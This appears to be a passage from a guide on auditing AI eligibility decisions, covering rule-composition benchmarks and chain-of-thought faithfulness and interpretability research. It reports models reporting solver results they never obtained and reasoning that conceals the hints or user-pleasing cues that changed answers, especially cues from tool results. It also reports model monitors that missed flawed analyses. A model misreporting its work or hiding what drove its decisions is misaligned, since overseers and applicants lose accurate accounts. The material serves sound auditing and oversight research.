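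The 225 cases came from four sets of rules. Two were requirements for British citizenship, with 56 cases on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. Another 68 cases concerned an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, and 58 concerned a construction insurance policy modeled on real clauses.

The leading models that the team tested got every citizenship case right. Those rules offer several ways to qualify but don't nest exceptions deeply. The spacecraft law does:

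| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 500 flight hours and a pilot's license |
| Exception | People aged 60 or over are exempt |
| Exception cancelled | The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions |
| Override | Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt |

In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft cases right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini got 51. On all three runs, both Claude models rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no license, although the last rule exempts her at any age.

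Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns in the errors. In "exemption anchoring", the model gives too little weight to the other routes after finding that an applicant fails the main requirement. Denying Maria because her income is over $1,800 would be an example. In "exception chain collapse", the model confuses which exception cancels which. These patterns describe the wrong answers but do not establish what happened inside the models.

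In the March tests, every error was a false denial. These errors affect applicants who cannot meet the main requirement, the people the exemptions are meant to protect.

### Repeated runs and a better prompt

Opus 4.6 had failed seven cases. The team ran each of them ten more times and got no right answers in 70 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would very probably be below 4.2%. Ten failures on any single case are weaker evidence, compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. Either way, taking a majority vote would not have helped, and consistent answers are not evidence that the answers are correct.

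The obvious remedy was to warn the model. A new prompt told it to consider each exemption independently and to watch for exception chains. Opus 4.6 then did worse:

| Prompt | False denials | False approvals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 0 | 61 of 68 |
| With the warning | 4 | 20 | 44 of 68 |

The model now approved people with 499 flight hours and people whose medical certificates had expired. It also applied the age exemption to orbital missions. GPT-5.4 made no errors with the old prompt and one with the new prompt.

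The team tried only one such prompt systematically, so another might work better. They have announced a test of three alternatives, including worked examples and a separate check of each route, but had not run it by July 2026. An agency that rewrites its instructions after a complaint still has to rerun every case in the answer key, including those the model previously got right, because rerunning only the seven failures here would have shown an improvement.

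### Different scores under the same model name

In April, the team repeated some of the tests with the same prompt and the same model names:

| Rules | Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Spacecraft | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Insurance | GPT-5.4 | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 extra cases. Neither company had announced a new version. Another model, GPT-5.3, was no longer available from OpenAI by then, so nobody could repeat its test.

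The change in Opus 4.6 is hard to attribute to chance, since the same cases had failed on every run a month earlier. The other two changes involve only two cases each and could be ordinary variation. A fault in the team's test software is also possible. The team had already corrected one such fault, which cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and lowered its measured score on 11 difficult insurance cases from 7 to 3. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did much worse when set to reason less, because they could not reproduce it.

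Whatever the cause, an agency that tested Opus 4.6 in March would have had an outdated result by April. Most of the changes this time were improvements, but the agency would not have known that without testing again. Agencies should ask the vendor for a version that won't change, if one is available, and rerun the same cases on a schedule. Simpson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5.4 at about two cents per case, so running all 32 heating grant combinations ten times would cost less than $7.

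### How much weight the experiment can bear

Aethis has a commercial interest in showing that models fail where its engine succeeds, but its team published their cases, prompts and results, along with corrections that weakened their argument.

The engine's score of 225 out of 225 shows only that the software runs its rules reliably, because those same rules determined which answers counted as correct. The evidence on whether the rules match the law is uneven. An experienced immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases, but the first author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them.

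This matters for the harder insurance cases that the team added in April, once the leading models had caught up on the original ones. On these 20 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got 19, and GPT-5.4 got all 20 when set to reason before answering. Every run that scored below 20 missed the same case, a claim for damage done to reach a defective part. The project was large enough for a later clause to restore cover for such damage, and the models approved the claim, but according to the answer key, an earlier condition had already excluded it. Simpson and colleagues count the approvals as model errors, and they may be right. But no specialist has checked the key, and models from two companies disagreed with it in the same way, so the key needs checking too.

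The team also designed 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so the scores don't measure how often models would fail on typical applications. All of these models now have successors, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so the March scores are also a poor guide to how a current model would perform for an agency. They are best read as evidence that a model can be reliable on simple rules and consistently wrong on nested ones.

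### The test on LegalBench

For rules that they had not written themselves, Simpson and colleagues turned to LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. They used nine tasks with 949 cases. In their system, Sonnet 4.6 answered small questions about each case, and the engine combined the answers. They compared it with three models that decided the whole case themselves:

| System | All nine tasks (949) | Three chosen tasks (99) | Six random tasks (850) |
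|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 94.8% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.8% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 92.6% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.7% | 89.9% | 59.5% |

In the first column, the engine scores higher than every model, and the overall differences are statistically significant. The other two columns are more informative because they separate the tasks the team chose from those picked at random. The engine helped a great deal on the three chosen tasks, which the team selected because their rules have several parts, such as the test for whether a statement is hearsay. But the team had seen the test cases for those tasks while adjusting its system. On the six random tasks, most of which asked a single question about a text, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was about one percentage point and could be due to chance.

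GPT-5.4's low score came largely from the prompt. LegalBench's standard prompt includes a few worked examples, and with them the model answered "yes" to nearly every question on one contract task and scored 54%. Without the examples, it scored 93% on the same 154 cases. The engine's system scored 97%. An auditor who tests only one wording could similarly misjudge a model's ability to apply a rule.

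The gain from the engine also depended on the model. On the full set of hearsay cases, the engine raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 77% to 90%, but Opus 4.7's only from 83% to 86%.

### Longer rules

The more rules a decision needs, the more chances a model has to get it wrong. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 816 problems using 95 real rules on airline baggage fees, basketball trades and income tax. It scored separately whether a model used each rule it needed, applied the rule correctly, and got the final answer right. On the easiest baggage problems, with no worked example, GPT-4o used 62% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 86% of those it used. It got the total right in only 2 of 100 problems, because a single mistake makes the total wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length, got 54 right. Both models are long out of date, but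 separate scores for choosing and applying rules are still useful in an audit.

Newer models have also had trouble with long chains of dependent steps. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 scenarios that each require applying five rules hidden among 200. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored the reasoning as well as the answer. The average score was 68 out of 100 when the longest chain had two links, 40 when it had three and 31 when it had four. Models correctly applied rules with exceptions 35% of the time, the lowest rate among the six types of rule.

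These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Yu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and a related one did the grading. Its scores generally tracked those of human graders but did not match them exactly. Three models generally did better when tested with fewer irrelevant rules. A model that handles the heating grant's rules on a single page may therefore do worse if the live system gives it the whole manual, so the composition test should include as much text as the live system does.

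Reasoning made a large difference to the model's accuracy in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026). The study used invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions to compare a model that applied the rules itself with a hybrid in which a rule engine controlled the process. With reasoning on, the model did about as well as the hybrid for up to 48 questions, getting at least 58 of 60 interviews right. It got 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The hybrid made no mistakes in its 770 runs. In a separate comparison without reasoning, the model alone got 10 of 30 conversations right, and the hybrid got all 30.

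Those figures suggest that a strong model that reasons before answering should cope with a rule as short as the heating grant's, but it may not cope with a full benefits program. The exact turning point will vary, since Handschuh and colleagues used mostly invented procedures, models from one family and their own rule engine.

### When the model has to ask questions

In the tests so far, the model had every fact it needed. A caseworker often doesn't, and has to decide what to ask. Toles and colleagues tested whether models can do this with BeNYfits, a set of conversations about the 82 New York benefits. One model played the applicant, and another asked questions until it was ready to decide which benefits the household qualified for.

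In one study of benefit eligibility, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 35.7 when told to reason before each step. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the rules for each benefit into a short program before the conversation began. Whenever the program stopped because a fact was missing, the model asked the applicant for it. This raised the score to 55.6 with nearly the same number of questions.

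The program kept the model from deciding before it had all the facts, as the models often did without it. The models still asked a child's age without checking that the household had a child, and they overlooked unusual cases such as children who live with their parents but are not their tax dependents. Nobody checked the generated programs before use. A score of 55.6 is far too low for real decisions, and one of the researchers who did the same task by hand for 39 decisions got about 90% right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gain from using a program is more relevant today than either score.

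Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests recent models on questions that people might ask about SNAP. Each of its 459 questions has a list of points that experts expect in a good answer, and the published scores use 230 of the questions. In a study first published in June, models covered an average of 28% of the expected points when they answered immediately, 33% when they could search the web, 53% when they could ask the person questions, and 58% when they could do both. By October 12, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77%.

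These scores measure the quality of advice, so an auditor should not read them as error rates for eligibility decisions. An answer can lose points for leaving out a warning about theft, or because a state doesn't publish its procedure. Vals AI's experts noticed that accuracy dropped when a question involved several interacting rules, such as those on household members and income deductions, but the test does not separate errors in combining rules from missing knowledge. The grading model's judgments matched those of experts on about 81% of the points checked, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

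The main lesson for an audit is that asking questions helps. If a system can question applicants, the auditor should withhold one fact at a time from the six cases and check whether the model asks for it when, and only when, that fact could change the decision.

### Handing composition to a rule engine

If its rules are correct, a rule engine prevents the kind of errors in combining criteria that Simpson and colleagues found. It evaluates each route separately, so a failed income test cannot affect the medical route.

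Small organizations can build such a system. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that a few staff use at a mental health organization in New Jersey. GPT-4 extracts details such as age, monthly income and savings from what a staff member types, and hand-coded formulas estimate which government benefits the person could get. The team tested whether staff found the tool useful and whether its referrals were good, but did not report how often the benefit estimates were right.

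The hybrid can be less accurate than a model working alone. Wang and colleagues had five models translate contract clauses into formal logic. A solver, software that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then decided whether the contract supported a given statement. For all five models, the solver was less accurate than the model was when it judged the formulas itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 74.5% for the solver and 83.0% for the model. The translations were often incomplete or wrong, and a solver cannot fill in an assumption that a contract leaves unstated.

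In that experiment, the models wrote new formulas for every contract, but an agency can code the heating grant's rules once and test them against the answer key before anyone applies. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against letting a model write new logic for each applicant than against rule engines in general.

A model can also draft the code that the agency then tests. In five trials by Handschuh and colleagues, a model turned one policy sentence into a rule that passed six hidden test cases, though two of the trials needed one correction each. The researchers point out that a draft can pass every test and still be wrong in a situation that no test covers.

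Decisions from appeal hearings could provide test cases that the programmers did not write. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses published decisions from California food assistance appeals, which record the agency's explanation, the applicant's facts and the outcome. Appeals overrepresent disputed cases, so they are good for finding faults in the code but not for estimating how common errors are.

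Extraction still needs all the tests described earlier, and they need repeating because an unannounced change in the model can alter the facts it extracts, and so the decision. Simpson and colleagues argue that a coded rule protects an agency from such changes because no model takes part in the decision. That is true when a person types in the facts, but not when a model reads them from a letter, as in their own LegalBench system.

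Safeguards on extraction can cause errors. Handschuh and colleagues required a word-for-word quotation for every fact. A small open model often could not quote exactly, so the system rejected correct values. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model working alone. An agency that adds a similar check should count how many correct facts it rejects.

The auditor also has to confirm that the engine made the decision. Every model Wang and colleagues tested sometimes reported a result as if it had run the solver, when the solver's actual result was different. The engine's own log should show the facts it received, the version of the rules and the result, which should match the one in the applicant's file.

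The model may still combine some criteria while extracting facts. If the form has a field for "medically frail", the model must weigh a person's conditions, treatment and ability to work before entering "yes", and the engine accepts that answer. This is why the engine added so little on the single-question LegalBench tasks, where it was about as accurate as the model supplying the facts. The agency can split such a field into smaller facts as far as the law allows, and send any remaining judgment to a person.

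*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes another way to handle doubtful facts. The facts the model extracts go into a network that represents the legal conditions, which outputs a probability for each condition and for eligibility overall. A caseworker could then see that Maria's certificate is clear but her medical costs are uncertain. The grant's rules have no category for an applicant who is 80% likely to qualify, so someone would still have to check the receipt.

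## What written reasoning and internal activity reveal about how the model decides

Most current models write out steps before they answer. For Maria, the model might write that her income is over the limit, but that her medical costs are above $300 and her savings are below $10,000, so she qualifies. If an auditor could trust these steps, they could use them to find where a decision went wrong, even for applicants whose cases are not in the answer key.

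Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. A model's reasoning may be unfaithful. For example, a model could deny Maria because an old note in her file lists her as ineligible, then write a paragraph about her income that never mentions the note.

Two studies from 2023 introduced the main ways of checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues added biasing hints to questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention the hints. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and found that the answer depended on the written steps far more in some tasks than in others.

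### Changing a written step

To apply the second method to Maria's case, the auditor stops the model after it has written "medical costs: $340, above the limit", changes the line to "$240, below the limit", and lets the model continue. If the decision depends on that line, the model should deny the grant. If it still approves, it probably used the figure in the letter or had settled on the answer before writing the line. The approval would be correct, since the letter still gives $340, but the auditor would know that the line is not a reliable guide to the decision.

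In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 open models that filled in a checklist or a similar structure before deciding. They chose tasks in which the checklist fully determines the right decision, so each edit had one correct result. They first counted how often a model's decision matched its own checklist, then how often the decision matched the checklist both before and after an edit. On a fact-checking task, the average fell from about 72% to 49%. On three of the four tasks, the average drop was between 18 and 23 percentage points.

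The drop in consistency was small for the strongest models when they graded chemistry answers, because the grade is a weighted sum of the checklist items and is hard to guess without them. It was large when a model could get the answer without relying on its written reasoning. When the largest model traced a short computer program line by line and predicted its output, the prediction agreed with the trace 74% of the time, but agreed both before and after the trace was edited only 16% of the time. The model could apparently work out the output from the program and ignore the trace. A model deciding eligibility from a benefits letter could do the same, because it can still read all the facts while it decides.

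The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for any system where a caseworker corrects the model's checklist and asks it to decide again. If the model has wrongly recorded that Maria has no certificate, correcting the entry may not reverse the denial.

Telling the models to treat the checklist as the highest authority did not reliably help. With the strongest wording, one model's score rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. The drop shrank to under three points in most cases when the model passed the checklist to a software tool that calculated the result. This amounts to using a rule engine, and the improvement suggests that many of the failures came from difficulty applying the checklist. Somov and colleagues tested open models and switched off the built-in reasoning of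 those that had it, so the figures may not hold for a current model that reasons at length.

Some written steps come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cutting the reasoning short at steps that models seemed to write after they had settled on an answer. The final answer stayed right, or improved, more often than when the researchers cut at a comparison step in the same problem. With Maria's letter, an auditor can stop the reasoning after each step and ask for a decision. If the model approves before it reaches her savings, the sentence about savings played no part in that approval.

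### Planting a cue

The other test adds something that should not affect the decision, such as a note from a former caseworker who thinks Maria is ineligible. The auditor runs the case with and without the note. Whenever the decision changes to match the note, the auditor checks whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Each of 498 multiple-choice questions came with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

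The results depended on the kind of hint and on who did the counting. A second method searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
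| Hidden data giving an answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods disagree. The word search counted any reference to what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then answers B could pass the word search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. An auditor has to define what counts as acknowledgment before looking at the results.

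According to Claude Sonnet 4, models least often acknowledged the hints that gave a previous answer or a professor's opinion. These are also the hints most like the contents of a benefits file, which may include an earlier denial or a doctor's or caseworker's opinion. Because some opinions are legitimate evidence, the auditor should plant only those that the rules make irrelevant.

These percentages do not generalize well from one study to another. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young later found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributed the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

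An agency that stores only the model's final answer would also lose most of the evidence that a cue had affected that answer. A rough word count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In these experiments the hint was part of the question, but in a benefits system it would usually be in a document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of what the user would like to hear. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, in which software fetches a file for the model. Each was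 either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

Among answers that matched the user's views, Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user. For all 15 models, this was 8 to 77 percentage points less common when the material came from a tool than when identically worded material did not. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. All 15 models also included such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

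The size of these gaps may not carry over to eligibility decisions, which are not about pleasing the user. Their direction is still a reason to plant cues where the live system would encounter them. If the system fetches scanned letters through a tool, the test should put the caseworker's note inside a scan. Putting it in the instructions would probably make the written reasoning look more informative than it is.

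### Whether a reader can catch the mistake

Faithful reasoning helps an auditor only if whoever reads it can spot the errors. Some agencies may want a second model to read the explanations, since nobody can check thousands of them by hand.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as readers of other models' reasoning, under generous conditions. A panel of three OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". For one model's analyses, the panel's labels were right 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Human reviewers had found 34 incorrect analyses across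 the three models that wrote them, and the panel labeled only four of these "incorrect". When the researchers required the panel to quote evidence from the code, it labeled almost no analyses "correct".

Two people given the same material agreed only moderately, so the task was hard. Checking that 62 is less than 65 is much easier, and a second model would probably do well on most of the heating grant's steps. The agency should still test this by giving the second model explanations with known mistakes and counting how many it finds.

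### Activations and linear probes

A language model produces internal activity as well as written reasoning. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per layer for each token. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, can record its activations.

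A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the activations contain a particular fact. Suppose an auditor runs several hundred letters through the model and saves the activations at the same point in each run, such as just before the decision. The auditor labels each set of activations by whether the applicant's medical costs are above $300, then trains the probe to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The boundary would be a straight line if each letter had two numbers and a flat sheet if it had three, and the same method works with thousands. If the boundary also correctly sorts letters that weren't used in training, the activations contain information about medical costs.

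Testing on new letters is essential because, with 256 letters and 4,096 numbers for each, a flat boundary can almost always separate the original letters perfectly, even if the auditor assigned the labels at random.

A successful probe may also reveal nothing beyond the text. In the study of security flaws, probes could detect from the activations whether an analysis contained a given reasoning step. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers on the written reasoning alone, and these did about as well. The researchers had recorded the activations while the model was processing its own written reasoning, so the probes may have detected the content of that text. An auditor should run the same comparison before relying on a probe.

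A probe also does not establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. The activations might contain Maria's age, her daughter's income and the name of her street, but only her age should affect the decision.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate two groups of internal states, without training a classifier. The "manifolds" are the two clouds of points, one for applicants who meet a criterion and one for those who do not. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), an early application to language models, describes the measure as the amount of linearly separable information per feature. For two groups, the formula is:

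capacity = 2/N*

Capacity is 2/N*, where 2 is the number of groups and N* is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep them apart. A flat boundary can separate the groups in a few dimensions if their clouds of points are compact and far apart, but needs many more if the clouds are tangled. Capacity is 0.2 when N* is 10 and 0.04 when N* is 50. For comparison, 256 points with coin-toss labels would typically need about 128 dimensions, for a capacity of about 0.016.

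Software can calculate N* without trying thousands of shadows. It multiplies every point in one group by −1, then takes the cone formed by the points in both groups, which is the set of all sums of their nonnegative multiples. It then draws a random vector, finds the nearest point in the cone and squares that point's distance from the origin. N* is the average of this squared distance over many draws. When the groups are easy to separate, the cone is narrow and the nearest point is usually close to the origin, so N* is small.

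The calculation has no settings to tune and no split between training and test letters, so an analyst's choices can affect the result less. But like a probe, it measures whether the information is present in a convenient form, not whether the model uses it.

### A laboratory eligibility task

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this measure to follow a model through an eligibility decision. Their task resembles the heating grant. A script wrote 256 short paragraphs about invented applicants, with varied wording, shuffled sentences and irrelevant details. The model had to check each applicant against four numerical criteria and combine the results through a fixed tree, in which each group and the final step used either "and" or "or":

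| Step | What the model evaluates |
|---|---|
| C1 | Age |
| C2 | Income |
| G1 | C1 and C2, or C1 or C2 |
| C3 | Credit score |
| C4 | Savings |
| G2 | C3 and C4, or C3 or C4 |
| Final | G1 and G2, or G1 or G2 |

The script first chose the result of every step and then made up facts to match, so the researchers knew the correct answer at each step. One applicant, Brian Hawkins, was 41 with an income of $63,000, a credit score of 730 and savings of $29,500. He met all four criteria.

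The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. For each criterion, the standard instructions required the model to copy the fact and the threshold, compare them, and write "Met" or "Not Met". For each group, it had to write out the logic and then the result. Because every answer had the same layout, the researchers could compare all 256 at the same stage.

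The researchers sorted the applicants by whether they met a given criterion and calculated the capacity at each stage. The signal for a criterion rose as the model worked on it, peaked just before the model wrote the result, and faded as the model moved on. It rose again when the model reached the group that depended on that criterion. In Maria's case, the equivalent would be a signal for medical costs that appears when the model checks the $340, fades while it considers her savings, and returns when it decides whether she passes the second bracket.

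The signals might have returned only because the model was about to write the earlier results again, as in "Met AND Met". To test this, the researchers had the model replace the logic line for each group and for the final decision with six asterisks. The signals still returned, and all 256 decisions were still correct, so the model was apparently retrieving the results for some purpose other than repeating them. However, the individual results still appeared earlier in its answer, so the experiment does not show that the model could decide correctly without writing them down.

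In a companion task with nested true-or-false expressions, the same model answered 99.2% correctly when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately. Writing out the steps therefore helps the model apply a long enough rule, whether or not each sentence it writes is accurate.

The companion task also showed how a probe can mislead. After the model finished a step, capacity soon fell close to its random baseline, but probes could still recover the result more than 90% of the time while the model worked on the next two steps. Chun and colleagues describe this as the difference between retaining information and having it ready for use. An auditor who relied on a probe might conclude that the model was still using Maria's certificate after it had moved on.

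### Right decisions with wrong steps

The fixed format produced perfect scores, but free prose did not. In the free version, the model still had to give each of the seven steps its own labeled line, but it could word the line as it liked:

| Model and instructions | Followed the format | All seven steps right | Right decision | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, fixed format | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
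| Ministral, fixed format with masked logic | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Ministral, free prose | 256 | 197 | 213 | 171 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, free prose | 255 | 111 | 166 | 54 |

Ministral used the required labels in all 256 free-prose answers, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 255, so failure to follow the format does not explain the lower scores. The fixed format may have helped by making the model put each fact next to its threshold before judging it. The masked version fits this explanation, since it kept those lines, dropped the group logic and lost no accuracy, but no experiment tested the explanation directly. The contract study by Wang and colleagues found that a strict structure does not always help, so an agency has to compare both versions on its own cases.

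Ministral made the right decision for 213 applicants but got every step right for only 197, so it reached at least 16 right decisions despite a wrong step. Qwen did this at least 55 times, or in a third of its right decisions.

For the last column, the model also had to finish with a correct answer line and a correct list of the criteria the applicant failed. For 26 applicants, Ministral got all seven steps right but made a mistake in those closing lines. Qwen did the same for 57 of the 111 applicants whose steps were all correct. An agency that copied the list into a denial letter could give the applicant a wrong reason even though the model's analysis was right.

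In the free-prose answers, too, the signal for each criterion rose and then fell back in both models. Chun and colleagues take this as evidence that written reasoning accompanies real computation and is not just an explanation added afterwards. Their results support that conclusion for this task, but there are several reasons not to extend it to a live benefits system.

The models were small, and every applicant faced the same tree of numerical thresholds, with no exceptions, missing facts or contradictory documents. The evidence is also mainly correlational. The researchers masked text, but in the eligibility task they did not alter the signal inside the model to see whether the decision changed. Capacity describes a whole set of applicants, so it can show that the model separates people with high medical costs from everyone else at the right moment, but not whether the model handled Maria's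 costs correctly.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of internal information by changing it and observing the effect. A common method, activation patching, records activations from one run and inserts them into another.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied how Alpaca handles a task much like an income test. They gave the model a lower and an upper price limit and asked it to answer yes only if an item's price was between them. Several ways of solving the task give the same correct answers, so they could not determine which one the model used from its answers alone.

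Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca should answer no for $9.50, which passes the lower limit but fails the upper one, and yes for $3.50. If part of the internal state records whether the price is below the upper limit, the researchers can copy that part from the $3.50 run into the $9.50 run, and the answer should change to yes. They repeated such exchanges across many pairs of prices and counted how often Alpaca's answer matched the prediction of each hypothesis:

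| What the model might represent internally | Highest share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Whether the price passes the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it passes the lower limit and whether it passes the upper limit | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% |
| The two limits as a single range | 72% |

Alpaca itself answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so the first two scores are about as high as one could expect. The results suggest that it checked the limits much as a person would and then combined the outcomes of those checks.

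The relevant information was spread across many activations, so the researchers used an automated search to find it. A search that flexible can find meaningless patterns. On an untrained model with random weights, it found a pattern that scored as high as 69%, but that pattern failed completely when the researchers changed the questions. In the real Alpaca, the pattern found with one pair of limits scored 94% on those limits and 95% on a new pair. It also still worked when they added irrelevant text or changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false".

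This is stronger evidence than a rising and fading signal, because the researchers changed the internal state and the answer changed with it. But the task was a single sentence with clearly stated numbers, and they had to restrict the distance between the limits because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Wu and colleagues also note that a high score does not rule out other correct descriptions, and that failing to find a mechanism does not prove it is absent.

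The search needs to start from a hypothesis, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls a "what-then-where" approach. For an eligibility system, the written rule is an obvious first hypothesis, but the auditor's hypotheses should also include likely mistakes, such as treating a failed income test as final.

Patching can also test whether a model relies on its written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen models chains of invented facts to follow, each two to six links long. They compared two interventions, editing a step's text and replacing the activations behind it while leaving the text unchanged. In each case they knew which answer the model should give if it relied on that step.

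For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and replacing the activations did so 76.9% of the time. Inserting the same activations at a random place did so only 11.3% of the time, so most of the written steps carried information to the answer. Editing the text may have had a higher rate than replacing the activations because a model can reread an altered sentence and adjust to it. The gap between these two methods was largest on the shortest chains, at about 20 points.

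The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, relied less on its written steps as the chains grew longer. Replacing the activations produced the predicted answer 68% of the time in chains of two links and 30% in chains of six. An agency that chooses a small model to save money should therefore be especially careful about trusting its explanations of long rules. But the tasks were simple lookups, and two models from one family are too few to establish a general pattern.

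### Disagreements about mechanisms

Claims about what happens inside a model are harder to check than claims that it made a wrong decision. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for shared standards and list common mistakes, including treating a successful probe as proof of causation and skipping tests on random models.

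Many such claims concern circuits, which are small sets of a model's components that are enough to preserve a behavior when researchers disable the rest. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied small models trained on logic proofs, some of which combined "and" with "or". They asked whether two versions of a model used the same circuit, and the answer depended on how they compared them. The two versions' lists of the most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

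Sheng and Fu also found that, in one model, some components belonged to the circuits for combined rules but not to those for the single rules. Disabling these components reduced accuracy on the combined rules while largely preserving it on the single ones. If the same were true of a benefits model, an auditor might eventually be able to locate a composition fault inside it. So far the evidence comes from models built for the experiment.

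*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. The kind of guided search that Wu and colleagues used did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking activations into features without specifying in advance what to look for, did no better than using the raw activations. If a vendor offers a dashboard of labeled features as proof that its model considers the right things, the auditor should ask what happens to the decision when someone changes one of those features.

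Li and colleagues used seven different analyses to look for a compact mechanism that leads models to change their answers after a hint from an authority, but did not find one. They note that the mechanism may be spread throughout the model, or that their methods may have missed it.

### What the auditor can do with different access

Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model. The table applies them to an eligibility system:

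| What the auditor can see | Useful tests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation shown to users | Change a fact or plant a cue and compare decisions | Whether the explanation reflects how the model decided |
| The provider's summary of the reasoning | Check whether the summary mentions the cue | Whether the provider's summary left something out or made the reasoning look tidier |
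| The full written reasoning | Edit a step or cut the reasoning short | Whether the model used something it did not write down |
| The weights and activations | Run probes and change internal states | Whether the same mechanism operates on other letters |

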